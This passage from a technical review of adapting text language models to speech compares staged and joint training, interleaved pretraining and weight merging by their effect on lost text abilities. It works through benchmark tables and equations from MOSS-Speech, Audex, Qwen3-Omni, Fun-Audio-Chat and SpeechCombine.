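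Audex also kept its text abilities unevenly, even though its text data covered mathematics, programming, conversation, tool use and long documents. On most tests, the finished model scored within 2.4 points of its backbone, helped by further training on text after the speech phases. But its score for following difficult instructions fell from 82.9% to 77.8%, and its accuracy at finding facts hidden in a million tokens of text fell from 99.0% to 83.4%. A version trained on everything in one phase scored zero at a million tokens and only 6% at 256,000. The replayed examples were at most 200,000 tokens long, far shorter than the longest test inputs but not much shorter than 256,000 tokens. Replaying long documents was evidently not enough by itself to preserve this ability.

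A small random sample of ordinary instruction data may contain few or no refusals, because harmful requests are rare. If such requests made up 1% of a collection, a sample of 1,400 examples would contain about 14. Text generated from only a document's opening marker might contain none, and Marek and colleagues didn't test refusals. This gap matters because even fine-tuning on harmless audio can weaken refusals, as *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports.

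Developers can fill this gap by giving the original backbone a set of harmful requests and replaying its refusals during speech training. For text models, *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which making refusals about 5% of the fine-tuning data was often enough to produce safe responses to about 95% of harmful prompts. The right share may be different for speech training, because the model also has to recognise harmful requests in speech. Some of the requests should therefore be spoken.

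A literature search found no controlled speech study that tested the effect of adding text refusals or preference pairs to the training mix. For preference pairs, a useful experiment would compare three versions of the training: one with no replay, one that replays only the better responses, and one that also uses the worse responses in a comparison loss. Testing all three on typed and spoken requests would show whether the comparison loss preserves judgements that imitating the better responses alone does not.

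## Training in stages

Developers usually train a speech model in several stages and freeze the backbone during the first, so that the new speech parts work reasonably well before the backbone's weights start to change. In the most direct test, on MOSS-Speech, freezing the backbone in the first stage cut the loss of text ability by about a third and also improved speech. Other experiments suggest that the order of training matters less than how much text the later stages contain.

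### What a stage is

The trainable weights, the training data, and the learning rate define a stage. All three differ between MOSS-Speech's two pretraining stages.

| Stage | Weights that change | Data | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | new speech parts only | about 3.9 million hours of speech, one pass | 0.0004 |
| 2 | all | the same speech, two passes, plus a tenth of a pass over a text collection | 0.00006 |

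The developers then trained the model on about 1.5 million question-answer pairs at a peak learning rate of 0.00001. When staged training like this works, it is hard to tell how much the order of the stages contributed.

### Why the new parts go first

Suppose a model has just received its speech tokens. Each token $v$ has an output vector $u_v$ with random values, and the model scores the token by multiplying $u_v$ with the backbone's final state $h$. If the correct next token is $y$, the gradient that reaches the backbone is

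$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = \sum_v p_v u_v - u_y$$

where $p_v$ is the probability the model gives to token $v$. For a word that the backbone already expects, $p_y$ is close to 1 and the two terms nearly cancel. For a new speech token, $p_y$ is close to zero, so they don't cancel. The gradient then pushes $h$ towards a random vector, which will itself soon change.

An untrained connector causes a similar problem at the input. At first its vectors carry almost no information about the recording, so the backbone can reduce the loss only by learning what transcripts usually look like. If the recordings are audiobooks, it learns to assign higher probability to audiobook language.

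Freezing the backbone forces the new parts to adapt to it, and lets developers train those parts at a high learning rate without applying that rate to the backbone. Kong and colleagues did this with Audex, and Fun-Audio-Chat's training also uses two learning rates.

This argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The MOSS-Speech paper gives a less specific reason for its frozen stage, which is to initialise the speech parameters and align them stably with text, and it doesn't report measurements of gradients. Its developers and Kong and colleagues also used AdamW, which rescales the updates to each weight, so a large gradient doesn't necessarily cause a large change. The gradients' poor direction is probably a more serious problem than their size.

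Freezing the backbone can also harm the encoder. According to the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's developers stopped training the encoder and connector together against a frozen backbone because the encoder may learn to compensate for the backbone's limitations and become worse at perceiving sound. They now train the connector first, then the encoder.

### MOSS-Speech with and without a frozen stage

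MOSS-Speech is built on Qwen3-8B and can speak its answers without first writing them as text. Its developers had compared the internal states of an earlier 28-layer model as it processed the same passage as text and as speech. The states grew more similar over roughly the first 11 layers and diverged in the last three. Speech and text therefore share the first 32 of MOSS-Speech's 36 layers, and each has its own final four. The speech layers start as copies of the text layers.

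*MOSS-Speech* reports what happened when the developers left out the frozen stage, and then the separate layers too. In the story tests, the model chooses between two spoken endings, so guessing would score 50%. In the easier version, the wrong ending is off topic. CMMLU is a Chinese counterpart of MMLU.

| Training | Spoken stories, easier (%) | Spoken stories, harder (%) | MMLU, typed (%) | CMMLU, typed (%) |
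|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original backbone) | – | – | 76.6 | 77.4 |
| Frozen stage, then all weights | 85.2 | 63.1 | 66.5 | 69.2 |
| Frozen stage, then one layer at a time | 84.8 | 62.6 | 68.8 | 69.3 |
| Frozen stage, then shared layers only | 83.3 | 63.5 | 67.3 | 69.3 |
| No frozen stage | 77.7 | 56.6 | 62.1 | 64.1 |
| No frozen stage, no separate layers | 77.1 | 55.8 | 61.0 | 63.7 |

Adding the frozen stage raised MMLU by 4.4 points and CMMLU by 5.0, and doubled the model's margin over guessing on the harder stories. The separate layers added about one point at most on these tests. Every version still lost at least 7.8 points on MMLU.

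How the developers unfroze the backbone made little difference. Unfreezing the shared layers one at a time, from last to first, kept MMLU 2.3 points higher than unfreezing everything at once, but CMMLU only 0.1 points higher. The developers considered the three methods comparable and chose the simplest.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Each version trained for about two passes over the speech data. If one of those passes was the frozen stage, the backbone had only half as long to change in the versions with freezing. The developers don't report the learning rate for the versions without a frozen stage, and a rate of 0.0004 on every weight could do a lot of damage by itself. They also don't say whether those versions included the text data from stage 2.

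The improvement on speech is harder to attribute to shorter backbone training, and separate evidence suggests that staging helps a model learn speech. *Voices as Handles* (2026) describes a system that learns to track who is speaking while its text model stays frozen, so forgetting can't affect the result. The system scored 83.7 on a question-answering test when it learned the tasks in stages and 56.3 when it learned them all at once. The version trained all at once could still tell voices apart fairly well (91.1, against 97.4 for the staged version), but its text model couldn't make good use of what it received. *SpeechLLMs for Large-scale Contextualized Zero-shot Slot Filling* (2025) also reports better results from several stages than from one when extracting specific details from speech.

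### What happens after unfreezing

In *SSR*, Tan, Inaguma and colleagues (2025) trained their model in two stages. They first froze a Llama 3 backbone and trained the connector, then froze the connector and trained the backbone.

Their connector cuts a recording at the boundaries between text tokens and produces one vector for each token. In the first stage, it learns to imitate the vectors that the backbone uses for the same tokens in writing. For a transcript of $m$ tokens, the loss is

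$$L = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[\lambda\big(1-\cos(z_i,h_i)\big) + \lVert z_i-h_i\rVert^2\Big]$$

where $z_i$ is the connector's vector, $h_i$ is the backbone's vector for the written token, and $\lambda$ is 5. The first term compares directions and the second compares the vectors as a whole. After training on about 50,000 hours of English speech, the system answered 61.7% of questions correctly on a partly spoken version of MMLU, with the question in speech and the options in writing. The typed MMLU score was still 65.3%, since the backbone had not changed.

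In the second stage, the backbone learned to predict each word of a transcript from the speech before it. Tan and colleagues compared full fine-tuning, LoRA at rank 256, and full fine-tuning with text as half of the samples.

| Second stage | Spoken stories after 20,000 steps (%) | MMLU after 5,000 steps (%) | MMLU after 20,000 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.2 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Speech only, full fine-tuning | 64.0 | 57.4 | 48.8 |
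| Speech only, LoRA | 62.9 | 58.2 | 54.0 |
| Half text, full fine-tuning | 63.2 | 63.1 | 63.0 |

Full fine-tuning on speech raised the score on stories by 1.8 points but lowered MMLU by 16.5, even at a learning rate of 0.000001. The connector was already trained, so random gradients from new parts can't explain the loss. MMLU also kept falling throughout the 20,000 steps, whereas damage from a bad start should have levelled off. The more likely cause is that the training material contained only transcripts of recordings, which a frozen first stage doesn't change.

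Adding text prevented most of the forgetting, but the second stage still made the model worse at answering spoken questions, and therefore worse as a voice assistant. After 5,000 steps on data that was half text, the word error rate on clear recordings had improved from 6.5% to 5.7%, while accuracy on the partly spoken MMLU had dropped from 61.7% to 48.1%. Most of this 13.6-point drop probably comes from a mismatch between the training and the test, because typed MMLU fell by only 2.2 points. In the second stage the model predicted words from either speech alone or text alone, but the test requires it to read written options after a spoken question. Tan and colleagues instead attribute the drop to a loss of text ability.

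Tan and colleagues also report that skipping the first stage caused severe forgetting in preliminary studies. All the versions in the table start with the trained connector, so they don't show how much the first stage helped.

### The case against stages

Training in stages can itself cause forgetting, because each stage may undo what the previous one taught. *Rethinking Continual Learning for Speech and Audio* (2026) describes this risk at each stage of the usual pipeline. Learning to take in speech can weaken text reasoning, instruction tuning can weaken the link between speech and text, and preference training can weaken instruction following, recognition and synthesis. The stage-by-stage losses that Hsiao and colleagues measured fit this description. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists similar findings for text models, including a loss of about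 2% on MMLU when preference training followed instruction tuning.

On this view, developers should train on text and speech together from the start. Suppose, for example, that a model has a single weight $\theta$, with a text loss of $\theta^2$ and a speech loss of $(\theta-1)^2$. If it is trained on text until the text loss stops falling, and then on speech until the speech loss stops falling, it ends at $\theta = 1$, where the text loss is 1. Training on both together ends at $\theta = 0.5$, where each loss is 0.25.

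But training on text first and then on an equal mixture also ends at 0.5. In this simple model, forgetting comes from leaving text out of the last stage, and the earlier stages make no difference. A real network has many possible end points, so the order of the stages may still affect which one it reaches.

Kong and colleagues compared the two approaches by training one version of Audex in stages and another in a single stage. Both versions had a warm-up for the connector and audio tokens, so the comparison doesn't test whether a warm-up is necessary.

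The results were mostly close. The staged version scored 86.3% on MMLU-Redux and the one-stage version 86.8%, and both scored 52.4% on a hard test of instruction following. Their word error rates on clear speech were 1.33% and 1.32%. The staged version did better on one mathematics competition (92.2% against 87.1%) and on spoken reasoning (88.0% against 84.6%). By far the largest difference was in finding facts in very long texts, which the one-stage version could hardly do.

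Kong and colleagues suspect that long texts and long recordings are too different for a model to learn at the same time. But extra text training could explain some of the staged version's advantage. It made 4.1 passes over the text data in total, compared with 2.5 for the unstaged version, and finished a full round of text instruction tuning before receiving any audio. Staging also took more computation, though the team found it easier to tune and much easier to keep stable.

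### Qwen3-Omni and the claim of no text loss

Alibaba's developers make the strongest claim for joint training. They say Qwen3-Omni matches text-only models of the same size, and that mixing different kinds of data during "the early stage of text pretraining" is a key ingredient.

The developers support this with a comparison of three base models, each with 30 billion parameters, of which about three billion are active for any one token. One is a text model, one is for vision, and the third also handles audio. They kept the text and image data, learning-rate schedules, batch sizes and number of passes over each kind of data the same. They also describe the training compute as exactly matched, but that can only be true for each kind of data separately, because the third model was also trained on audio. It had additional images and video compared with the text model too, so comparing those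 two models doesn't isolate the effect of audio.

On 13 text tests, the model with audio scored higher than the text model on seven, lower on five and the same on one. Its largest loss was 1.0 point and its average gain was 0.7 points. This is good evidence that a model can learn about sound and images without losing text ability if it gets the same text training as before.

It is much weaker evidence for mixing the data early, because the developers didn't test a model that received audio late. The word "early" is also misleading if these models followed the main training recipe. That recipe starts with the weights of Qwen3, a finished text model, and keeps them frozen while the connectors and encoders train. All the weights then train on about two trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of them text. A developer could equally call this staged training with a lot of replay.

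The finished assistants matched their text counterparts less closely than the base models did. The instruct version of Qwen3-Omni scored lower than the text-only model on 10 of 11 tests. It scored 81.0% on IFEval, compared with 84.7% for the text-only model, and 76.0% on logic puzzles, compared with 90.0%, although the developers describe the two models as on par. The loss may have arisen in post-training, since the base models were level. Training for speech may not be the cause, because the developers didn't match the two assistants' post-training as they had matched the base models.

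The successor, Qwen3.5-Omni, started from Qwen3.5 and went through the same three pretraining stages. The second stage used about four trillion tokens, including 0.92 trillion of text and 1.99 trillion of audio. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* compares only finished models, and the developers credit the model's good instruction following partly to distillation and reinforcement learning after pretraining. The model's scores are therefore weak evidence about the effect of the order of pretraining.

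*Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) tests joint training from scratch. Models of six sizes, from 71 million to three billion parameters, were trained on 250 billion text tokens and up to 75 billion multimodal tokens. Their overall text scores were about the same with and without the multimodal data. But that data was visual, and speech may affect text abilities differently, especially if the model also has to produce it.

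### Interleaved speech and text

Interleaved pretraining alternates between speech and text within a passage, so the model must continue in one form what began in the other. In *Data-Centric Lessons to Improve Speech-Language Pretraining*, Udandarao, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter text model this way in a single stage, on a mix of 60% plain text and 40% interleaved passages. They gave the new speech tokens random vectors and trained the whole language model from the first step.

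The untrained parts don't appear to have done severe lasting damage to this model's text abilities. Its MMLU score rose from 62.2% to 64.1%, while its average on nine other English tests fell from 62.4% to 60.4%. New learning may have masked some forgetting, because the text came from a later phase of training that the original model had not yet had. In the team's final model, accuracy on school mathematics rose from 47.1% to 71.9%, and that gain probably came mainly from the text rather than from the podcasts and talk shows. The result still shows that a frozen stage isn't always necessary, though damage done in the first few thousand steps can also be repaired over a run of 200,000 steps with plenty of text.

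The arrangement of the interleaved passages affected speech more than text. Cutting the average length of a spoken chunk from 19.2 to 5.2 seconds raised accuracy on spoken questions from 37.6% to 40.7%, with almost no change on text. Strictly alternating speech and text, rather than switching at random, added another point but lowered text scores by about half a point. The divergence between the model's predictions after a spoken question and after a typed one fell from 3.20 to 2.21 with shorter chunks, and to 1.47 when the team added synthetic questions and answers.

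The prediction target mattered more than the arrangement. When Udandarao and colleagues trained a model to predict only the text in the interleaved passages, its MMLU score rose from 65.2% to 67.3% and its accuracy on spoken questions rose from 42.4% to 51.8%. However, a model trained this way needs a separate component to speak.

*Scheduled Interleaved Speech-Text Training for Speech-to-Speech Translation with LLMs* (2025) tests the order in which a model sees interleaved data, starting with a high proportion of text and lowering it by ten percentage points every 300 steps. Early in training, the model's internal representations of speech and text were much more similar than those of a version trained without the schedule. This result supports introducing speech gradually, at least for learning to translate it, but the similarity doesn't show whether the model kept its general text abilities.

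### How much is due to order

Text data seems to protect the backbone more than a careful order of stages does, though this is a rough comparison between models that differ in many ways. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, which kept the order the same, making half of the second-stage data text saved 14.2 MMLU points after 20,000 steps. The frozen stage in MOSS-Speech saved 4.4 points, some of which may be due to the learning rate or to training the backbone for less time. VoiceTextBlender kept nearly all its text ability with a single stage that included text, while a two-stage version without text lost much of it.

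A fair test of training order would vary only whether the new speech parts were trained beforehand, giving every version the same text, the same learning rate for the backbone and the same number of updates to it. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026) uses a similarly controlled design for a different question, whether speech models transcribe internally, and varies the starting weights and the share of interleaved data. For forgetting, it would be most useful to repeat the test with several shares of text and several lengths of training. If a frozen stage mainly prevents early damage, its benefit should shrink as the share of text or the length of training increases.

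## Merging speech-trained weights with the original text model

Merging combines the weights of two or more models by arithmetic. It needs no training data, so a developer can try it after speech adaptation has damaged a model's text abilities. Merging has worked best in SpeechCombine, a July 2026 model that adds the effect of instruction tuning to a base model trained on speech. SpeechCombine kept most of its text model's abilities and detected emphasis much better than other speech models, but it needs a separate recogniser to supply the words. The evidence for averaging a speech model's weights with those of the original text model is weaker.

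### Averaging the weights

Interpolation takes a weighted average of each weight in the speech-adapted model and the same weight in the original text model:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \mu\,\theta_{\text{speech}} + (1-\mu)\,\theta_{\text{text}} = \theta_{\text{text}} + \mu\,(\theta_{\text{speech}}-\theta_{\text{text}})$$

The mixing weight $\mu$ is between 0 and 1. If speech training moved a model weight from 1.10 to 1.30, a $\mu$ of 0.5 moves it back to 1.20. The second form of the equation shows that interpolation undoes the same share of every change, so it can't separate the changes that helped the model understand speech from the ones that harmed its text abilities.

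Averaging two unrelated networks usually gives a useless one, because their internal units are in different orders and the average mixes units with different jobs. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain that models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint mostly avoid this problem, since each unit keeps its role. They also give a limit on the loss $\ell$ of an even average:

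$$\ell(\theta_{\text{avg}}) \le \frac{\ell(\theta_1)+\ell(\theta_2)}{2} + \frac{K}{8}\,\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2$$

Here $K$ is the fastest rate at which the slope of the loss can change. The last term quadruples when the distance between the models doubles, so merging is safer if speech training hasn't moved the weights far.

This limit is more reassuring for text than for speech. On text, the first term is halfway between the original model's loss and the higher loss of the speech-trained model. On speech, the first term is high because the original model was never trained on speech. Merging could therefore remove much of the new speech ability without the loss exceeding the limit.

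### A test with animal sounds

*Model Merging Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Bioacoustic Foundation Models* (Marincione, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2025) measures what a model gains and loses as $\mu$ changes. The model is NatureLM-audio, which identifies animals from recordings. Its developers made it by training a Llama 3.1 instruct model with LoRA for about two million steps on pairs of audio and text.

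NatureLM-audio named the species correctly in 60% to 80% of recordings when the prompt asked for only the common name or only the scientific name. When the prompt asked for both, accuracy fell to 6% on marine mammals and 12% on birds. In one case the model gave both names correctly in separate replies, but failed to follow the combined instruction and responded with a remark about male courtship behaviour.

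For a model trained with LoRA, interpolation simply multiplies the LoRA correction by $\mu$, so each adapted matrix becomes

$$W + \mu\,\frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

A developer can therefore try many merges by changing one number, $\mu$. With $\mu$ at about 0.7, accuracy on the combined prompt rose from 6% to 45% for marine mammals and from 12% to 63% for birds. Below 0.5 it dropped sharply, because the model was losing its knowledge of animal sounds. Accuracy on the single-name prompts fell steadily as $\mu$ fell, so the model followed instructions better but lost some of its skill at the original task.

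The best setting also depended on the task. In another test, the prompt listed 40 species from families absent from the training data, and the model had to choose one. Merging raised the F1 score, which reflects both wrong and missed identifications, from 0.09 to 0.28. In a version with only two species, NatureLM-audio rarely confused them but often named an animal that wasn't on the list. Those answers disappeared as $\mu$ fell, and the best trade-off was at around $\mu = 0.4$.

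These results show that a developer can recover instruction following without more training. But the tests used only questions about recordings, so they don't measure how well the model handles text-only prompts. NatureLM-audio also answers in text, and merging may do more harm to a model that produces speech.

### Why merging failed in the Llama experiment

In the three-stage experiment by Hsiao and colleagues, merging without replay recovered almost none of the lost text ability. Their linear merge gave a weight of only 0.02 to the original model, 0.03 to the model saved after the recognition stage, 0.05 to the one saved after the synthesis stage, and 0.90 to the final model.

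Suppose a weight was 1.00 in the original model and 1.05, 1.15 and 1.20 after the three stages. The merged value is

$$0.02(1.00) + 0.03(1.05) + 0.05(1.15) + 0.9(1.20) = 1.189$$

which keeps almost 95% of the change. An even average of the first and last models would give 1.10. The two intermediate models couldn't help much either, because they had already forgotten a lot.

TIES and DARE, the team's other two methods, moved the model back toward its original weights even less. TIES discards the smallest weight changes and resolves conflicts between increases and decreases, while DARE discards changes at random and enlarges the rest. Both methods used the original model only as a starting point and added the changes to it. They weighted the changes from the three stages by 0.04, 0.06 and 0.9, which sum to 1, and kept 90% of the changes. Weakening LoRA, the team's other remedy, was equivalent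 to a $\mu$ of at least 0.875. None of these settings came near the range that worked for NatureLM-audio.

A lower $\mu$ might still not have fixed this model, since even the mild merge made its spoken answers much worse after training with replay. The original Llama model had no trained vectors for the speech tokens, so its values for them were of no use in the merge. A stronger merge would probably need to leave those vectors out or be followed by more speech training.

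### Merging between two rounds of training

Fun-Audio-Chat's developers trained the model again after merging because a high learning rate makes it forget its text abilities, while a low one makes it learn speech too slowly. They first trained the speech parts with the backbone frozen. They then trained the encoder, the connector and all the backbone's weights, lowering the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.00001.

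Next they merged the resulting model, $M_1$, with the original text model, $M_0$:

$$M_r = \alpha M_1 + (1-\alpha)M_0$$

The merge uses the same interpolation formula, but here $\alpha$ is the mixing weight rather than LoRA's scaling factor. With $\alpha$ set to 0.5, the merge undid half of every weight change from speech training. A second round of full fine-tuning then used a learning rate of 0.000001, down from 0.00001. This round can restore speech skills that the merge weakened, and its low learning rate limits how far the weights move away from the text model again.

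*Fun-Audio-Chat Technical Report* says this procedure substantially reduced forgetting. The eight-billion-parameter version scored 83.21 on spoken VoiceBench, compared with 76.93 for the best of six other models of about that size. It scored 78.52% on spoken IFEval, 12 points above the next-best model.

Those scores are for the finished model, after preference training, so they don't show how much merging contributed. Its backbone, Qwen3-VL-8B, is also newer than those of several competitors. The training data may have helped too. For both rounds, the developers used speech synthesised from billions of text tokens and dropped clips that a speech recogniser transcribed too inaccurately. Synthesised speech can cover many more subjects than recorded speech, which should reduce forgetting with or without a merge.

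The report attributes the procedure to an earlier model by members of the same laboratory. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe that model in *DrVoice*, but the June 2025 version of their paper doesn't include merging. They trained DrVoice from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in one round, at the same low learning rates as Fun-Audio-Chat's second round. When DrVoice answered in text, it averaged 75.1% on two sets of spoken questions, slightly above the previous best model. A backbone can therefore learn to answer spoken questions without a high-rate stage, at least when it trains on 17,800 hours of conversations. Fun-Audio-Chat used millions of hours, and a low rate may be too slow at that scale.

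The ablations in that version, which remove one part of the system at a time, test the speech encoder, the speech output module and the mix of response formats, but not merging. Removing the mix of formats, which included typed questions with text answers, lowered accuracy on typed Llama Questions to 68.3%. In every other case, accuracy stayed between 73% and 75%. Any ablation of merging would have to be in the later version, which Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) published at the International Conference on Learning Representations. To isolate the effect of merging, a developer would need to run both rounds of training twice on the same data, once with the merge between rounds and once without it.

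### Adding the effect of instruction tuning

Du and colleagues merged in a different way to make SpeechCombine. They trained the base model on speech, so there was no assistant behaviour for the speech data to damage. They then added the difference between the released instruct and base models:

$$\theta_{\text{SC}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{speech}}-\theta_{\text{base}}) + (\theta_{\text{inst}}-\theta_{\text{base}})$$

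The factor $\lambda$ scales only the change from speech training, and they set it to 0.85. If a weight is 1.00 in the base model, 1.10 in the instruct model and 1.20 after speech training, the result is

$$1.00 + 0.85(0.20) + 0.10 = 1.27$$

Since $\theta_{\text{base}}$ plus the last difference is $\theta_{\text{inst}}$, the formula also describes an instruct model with 85% of a speech change added. Interpolation has the same form, but its speech change comes from a different source. Developers typically train the instruct model itself on speech, as Fun-Audio-Chat's did, and then interpolate to try to undo some of the damage.

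Addition relies on the premise that the two changes combine without interfering. Within one weight matrix this is exactly true. If $S$ is the change from speech and $I$ the change from instruction tuning, then $(W+S+I)x = Wx + Sx + Ix$. But the output of one layer is the input to the next, and two layers in a row give

$$(W_2+S_2+I_2)(W_1+S_1+I_1)x$$

Multiplying this out produces the terms $S_2I_1x$ and $I_2S_1x$, which combine one layer's speech change with another layer's instruction change. Neither training run included these terms, so nothing ensures they are harmless.

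Suppose a model has two layers, each with a single weight of 1. Speech training adds 0.2 to each weight, and instruction tuning adds 0.1. For an input of 1, the base model outputs 1, the speech-trained model 1.44 and the instruct model 1.21. Adding the two separate effects to the base output gives 1.65, but the combined model outputs $1.3^2 = 1.69$. The extra 0.04 comes from terms that multiply one change by the other. These terms stay small when the changes are small, which is one reason to set $\lambda$ below 1. A real model has dozens of layers with nonlinear steps between them, so only an experiment can show whether the interference matters.

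The theory of averaging doesn't show whether the summed weights will perform well, because they don't lie between the two trained models. With $\lambda = 1$, the average of the speech-trained and instruct models is only halfway from the base model to the sum, so the average could perform well even if the sum performs poorly.

### What SpeechCombine can do

Du and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen3-8B with LoRA on about 30,000 hours of speech, mostly audiobooks. Each sentence appears first as a transcript and then as tokens that describe how the speaker says it. Each word has five values (typical pitch, pitch range, pitch slope, duration and energy), each rounded to one of 512 levels.

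Many sentences also come with a written caption describing the delivery. For "I wanted a *soft* yolk", a caption might mention a high pitch and stress on "soft". The model learns to produce speech that matches a description when the caption comes first, and to describe what it hears when the caption comes last. None of the training examples involve following an instruction.

The table compares SpeechCombine with a cascade that uses the Qwen3-8B instruct model and with the same instruct model trained on the 30,000 hours without merging. All scores are percentages except in the last row, which gives a composite score for conveying the requested emotion while saying the right words. MMSU is the knowledge test from VoiceBench.

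| Task | Cascade | Instruct model trained on speech | SpeechCombine |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science) | 83.29 | 78.46 | 86.59 |
| MMSU (knowledge) | 73.22 | 68.21 | 73.38 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.61 | 87.05 | 90.03 |
| MLC (reasoning) | 93.26 | 85.31 | 93.97 |
| MLCpro (harder reasoning) | 94.13 | 88.27 | 89.01 |
| TruthfulEval (avoiding false claims) | 71.12 | 42.11 | 60.09 |
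| Understanding emotion | 55.42 | 47.15 | 52.70 |
| Detecting emphasised words (F1) | 19.91 | 2.48 | 60.84 |
| Speaking with a requested emotion | 5.06 | 24.23 | 45.42 |

Du and colleagues describe SpeechCombine's text results as on par with the cascade or better, which is fair for three of the six text tasks. On the other three, it scored 4.6, 5.1 and 11.0 points lower than the cascade. But it beat the unmerged model on all six, and on TruthfulEval it avoided over 60% of that model's drop in score.

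SpeechCombine's most impressive result was in detecting emphasis. It found 68% of the emphasised words, and 55% of the words it picked were correct. The next best model, GPT-4o-Audio, had an F1 score of 43.0, and Fun-Audio-Chat had 28.8. However, the cascade did slightly better than SpeechCombine on emotion, even though it received only the words and not the speaker's tone. The researchers suspect they had too little emotion data, since only about 100 hours of their speech had captions that mentioned emotion, compared with more than 15,000 hours for emphasis.

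SpeechCombine's speech skills depend on the captions. When the team left them out of training, the score for speaking with a requested emotion fell from 45.42 to 27.18, and emphasis detection also got much worse. The speech-trained base model without the instruction difference still reached an F1 of 40.38 on emphasis detection when the prompt used worked examples to explain the task. The base model had already learned much of this skill from speech training, and adding the instruction difference made it easier to use on request.

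### How much of the speech change to keep

Choosing $\lambda$ involves a trade-off between text and speech skills. The table shows the scores Du and colleagues report for different values.

| $\lambda$ | OpenBookQA | MMSU | Understanding emotion | Detecting emphasis (F1) | Speaking with emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 89.89 | 77.78 | – | – | – |
| 0.70 | 88.13 | 76.64 | – | – | – |
| 0.80 | 86.81 | 74.26 | 62.04 | 55.79 | 37.91 |
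| 0.85 | 86.59 | 73.38 | 50.75 | 60.84 | 45.42 |
| 0.90 | – | – | 50.99 | 64.57 | 41.95 |
| 1.00 | – | – | 29.87 | 60.47 | 43.22 |

The emotion score at 0.85 is two points lower here than in the main comparison, so a two-point difference means little. The researchers recommend values from 0.6 to 0.85 for text tasks and from 0.8 to 1 for speech tasks. Below 0.6, the model stops recognising the speech tokens.

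The score for understanding emotion doesn't fit this pattern. It halved as $\lambda$ rose from 0.80 to 1.00, although the model kept more of what it had learned from speech. The task is to reply empathetically to the speaker, which requires assistant behaviour as well as hearing. A larger weight change from speech training may interfere with that behaviour, as the mixed terms would suggest.

The text scores are also a reason to doubt the comparison with the cascade. If $\lambda$ were zero, the formula would return the plain instruct model, and the system would be the cascade. Text scores rise as $\lambda$ falls, reaching 89.89% on OpenBookQA and 77.78% on MMSU at $\lambda = 0.60$. The cascade should score at least as high, since training on audiobooks is unlikely to have improved the model's knowledge of science, but it scored 83.29% and 73.22%.

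A more likely explanation is a difference in testing. Du and colleagues wrote special prompts to make SpeechCombine answer in the format the benchmarks require, and the cascade may not have had them. If so, SpeechCombine loses more text ability than it appears to in the main comparison. Its MMSU score is already 4.4 points lower at 0.85 than at 0.60.

The results at $\lambda = 1$ also help test whether speech training should start from the base model. At this setting SpeechCombine keeps the whole speech change, as the unmerged instruct model does, and both models were trained on the same recordings. SpeechCombine's F1 on emphasis detection was 60.47, compared with 2.48 for the unmerged model. The published emphasis figures are identical at $\lambda = 0.95$ and $\lambda = 1.00$, so one row may be a copying error, but that could hardly explain such a large gap. SpeechCombine also had extra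 help with its prompt and output format. Without that formatting help and with reasoning turned off, its F1 at the usual $\lambda$ of 0.85 was still 27.73. Starting from the base model therefore seems to matter a good deal for detecting emphasis.

### Where the two changes interfere

SpeechCombine needed several corrections that would be unnecessary if the two changes did not interfere with each other. An instruct model ends its answer with a special marker, which never occurs in audiobooks. With speech training on ordinary transcripts, the merged model would no longer produce this marker reliably. The team therefore added it after a random 20% of the training transcripts and, less often, added the marker that ends a stretch of reasoning.

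The merged model's reasoning was unstable. Even after the marker that starts reasoning, the model sometimes continued the text as a base model would. The team made every stretch of reasoning begin with "Okay", as Qwen's often does, and blocked the model from ending it before 160 tokens. They also banned speech tokens during reasoning, because otherwise the reasoning tended to degenerate into meaningless strings of those tokens. Without reasoning, accuracy on OpenBookQA fell from 86.59% to 64.83%.

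To control the format of the answers, the team also blocked speech tokens in text passages and required them afterwards. With reasoning turned off, removing these controls barely changed the results for OpenBookQA or emotional speech, but cut the emphasis detection F1 from 53.14 to 27.73.

SpeechCombine also tended to ignore the pitch and timing of the speech it was given. When asked which word a speaker had emphasised, it reasoned about which word ought to be emphasised, given the sentence. The researchers had to start its reasoning with "Based on the prosody" before it used the pitch and timing values, though it needed no such prompt to produce expressive speech. Merging gave the model both text and speech skills, but it didn't reliably use the speech skills when a question required them.

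SpeechCombine's biggest limitation is that it relies on an external recogniser. It is in effect a cascade in which the text model receives the recogniser's transcript, along with speech tokens that convey only how each word was spoken. The transcript avoids most of the speech-text mismatch and probably makes merging easier, since speech training has less to change. The experiment doesn't show that the same merging method would work for a model such as GLM-4-Voice, which has to get the words from its speech tokens. SpeechCombine's tokens also leave out voice quality and accent.

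The method worked less well with other backbones. SpeechCombine scored 72.52% on OpenBookQA when built from Olmo 3 and 62.85% when built from Llama 3.1. On emphasis detection, both had an F1 of about 33, roughly half the Qwen version's. Du and colleagues attribute the lower scores to weaker text models. That can't easily explain the Llama result on OpenBookQA, because the Llama 3.1 instruct model has two VoiceBench scores, and even the lower one is almost 10 points higher. The two papers used different prompts, so the comparison is rough, but the Llama version probably lost some text ability in the merge. Du and colleagues tested several values of $\lambda$ only with Qwen, and a lower value might suit Llama better.

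## Preference and reinforcement training after speech adaptation

Many developers finish a speech model by training it on judgements of its answers. This stage can make the answers more helpful or sympathetic. But it usually keeps the model close to its state just after speech adaptation, so it does little to restore text abilities the model has already lost. Recovering those abilities requires a training target from a model that still has them.

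The practice is recent. *WavChat* (2024), a survey of spoken dialogue models, called research on preference training for them "virtually absent".

### The DPO objective

Preference training balances reward against change. *FlexSpeech* (2025), which describes a text-to-speech system, gives the usual objective:

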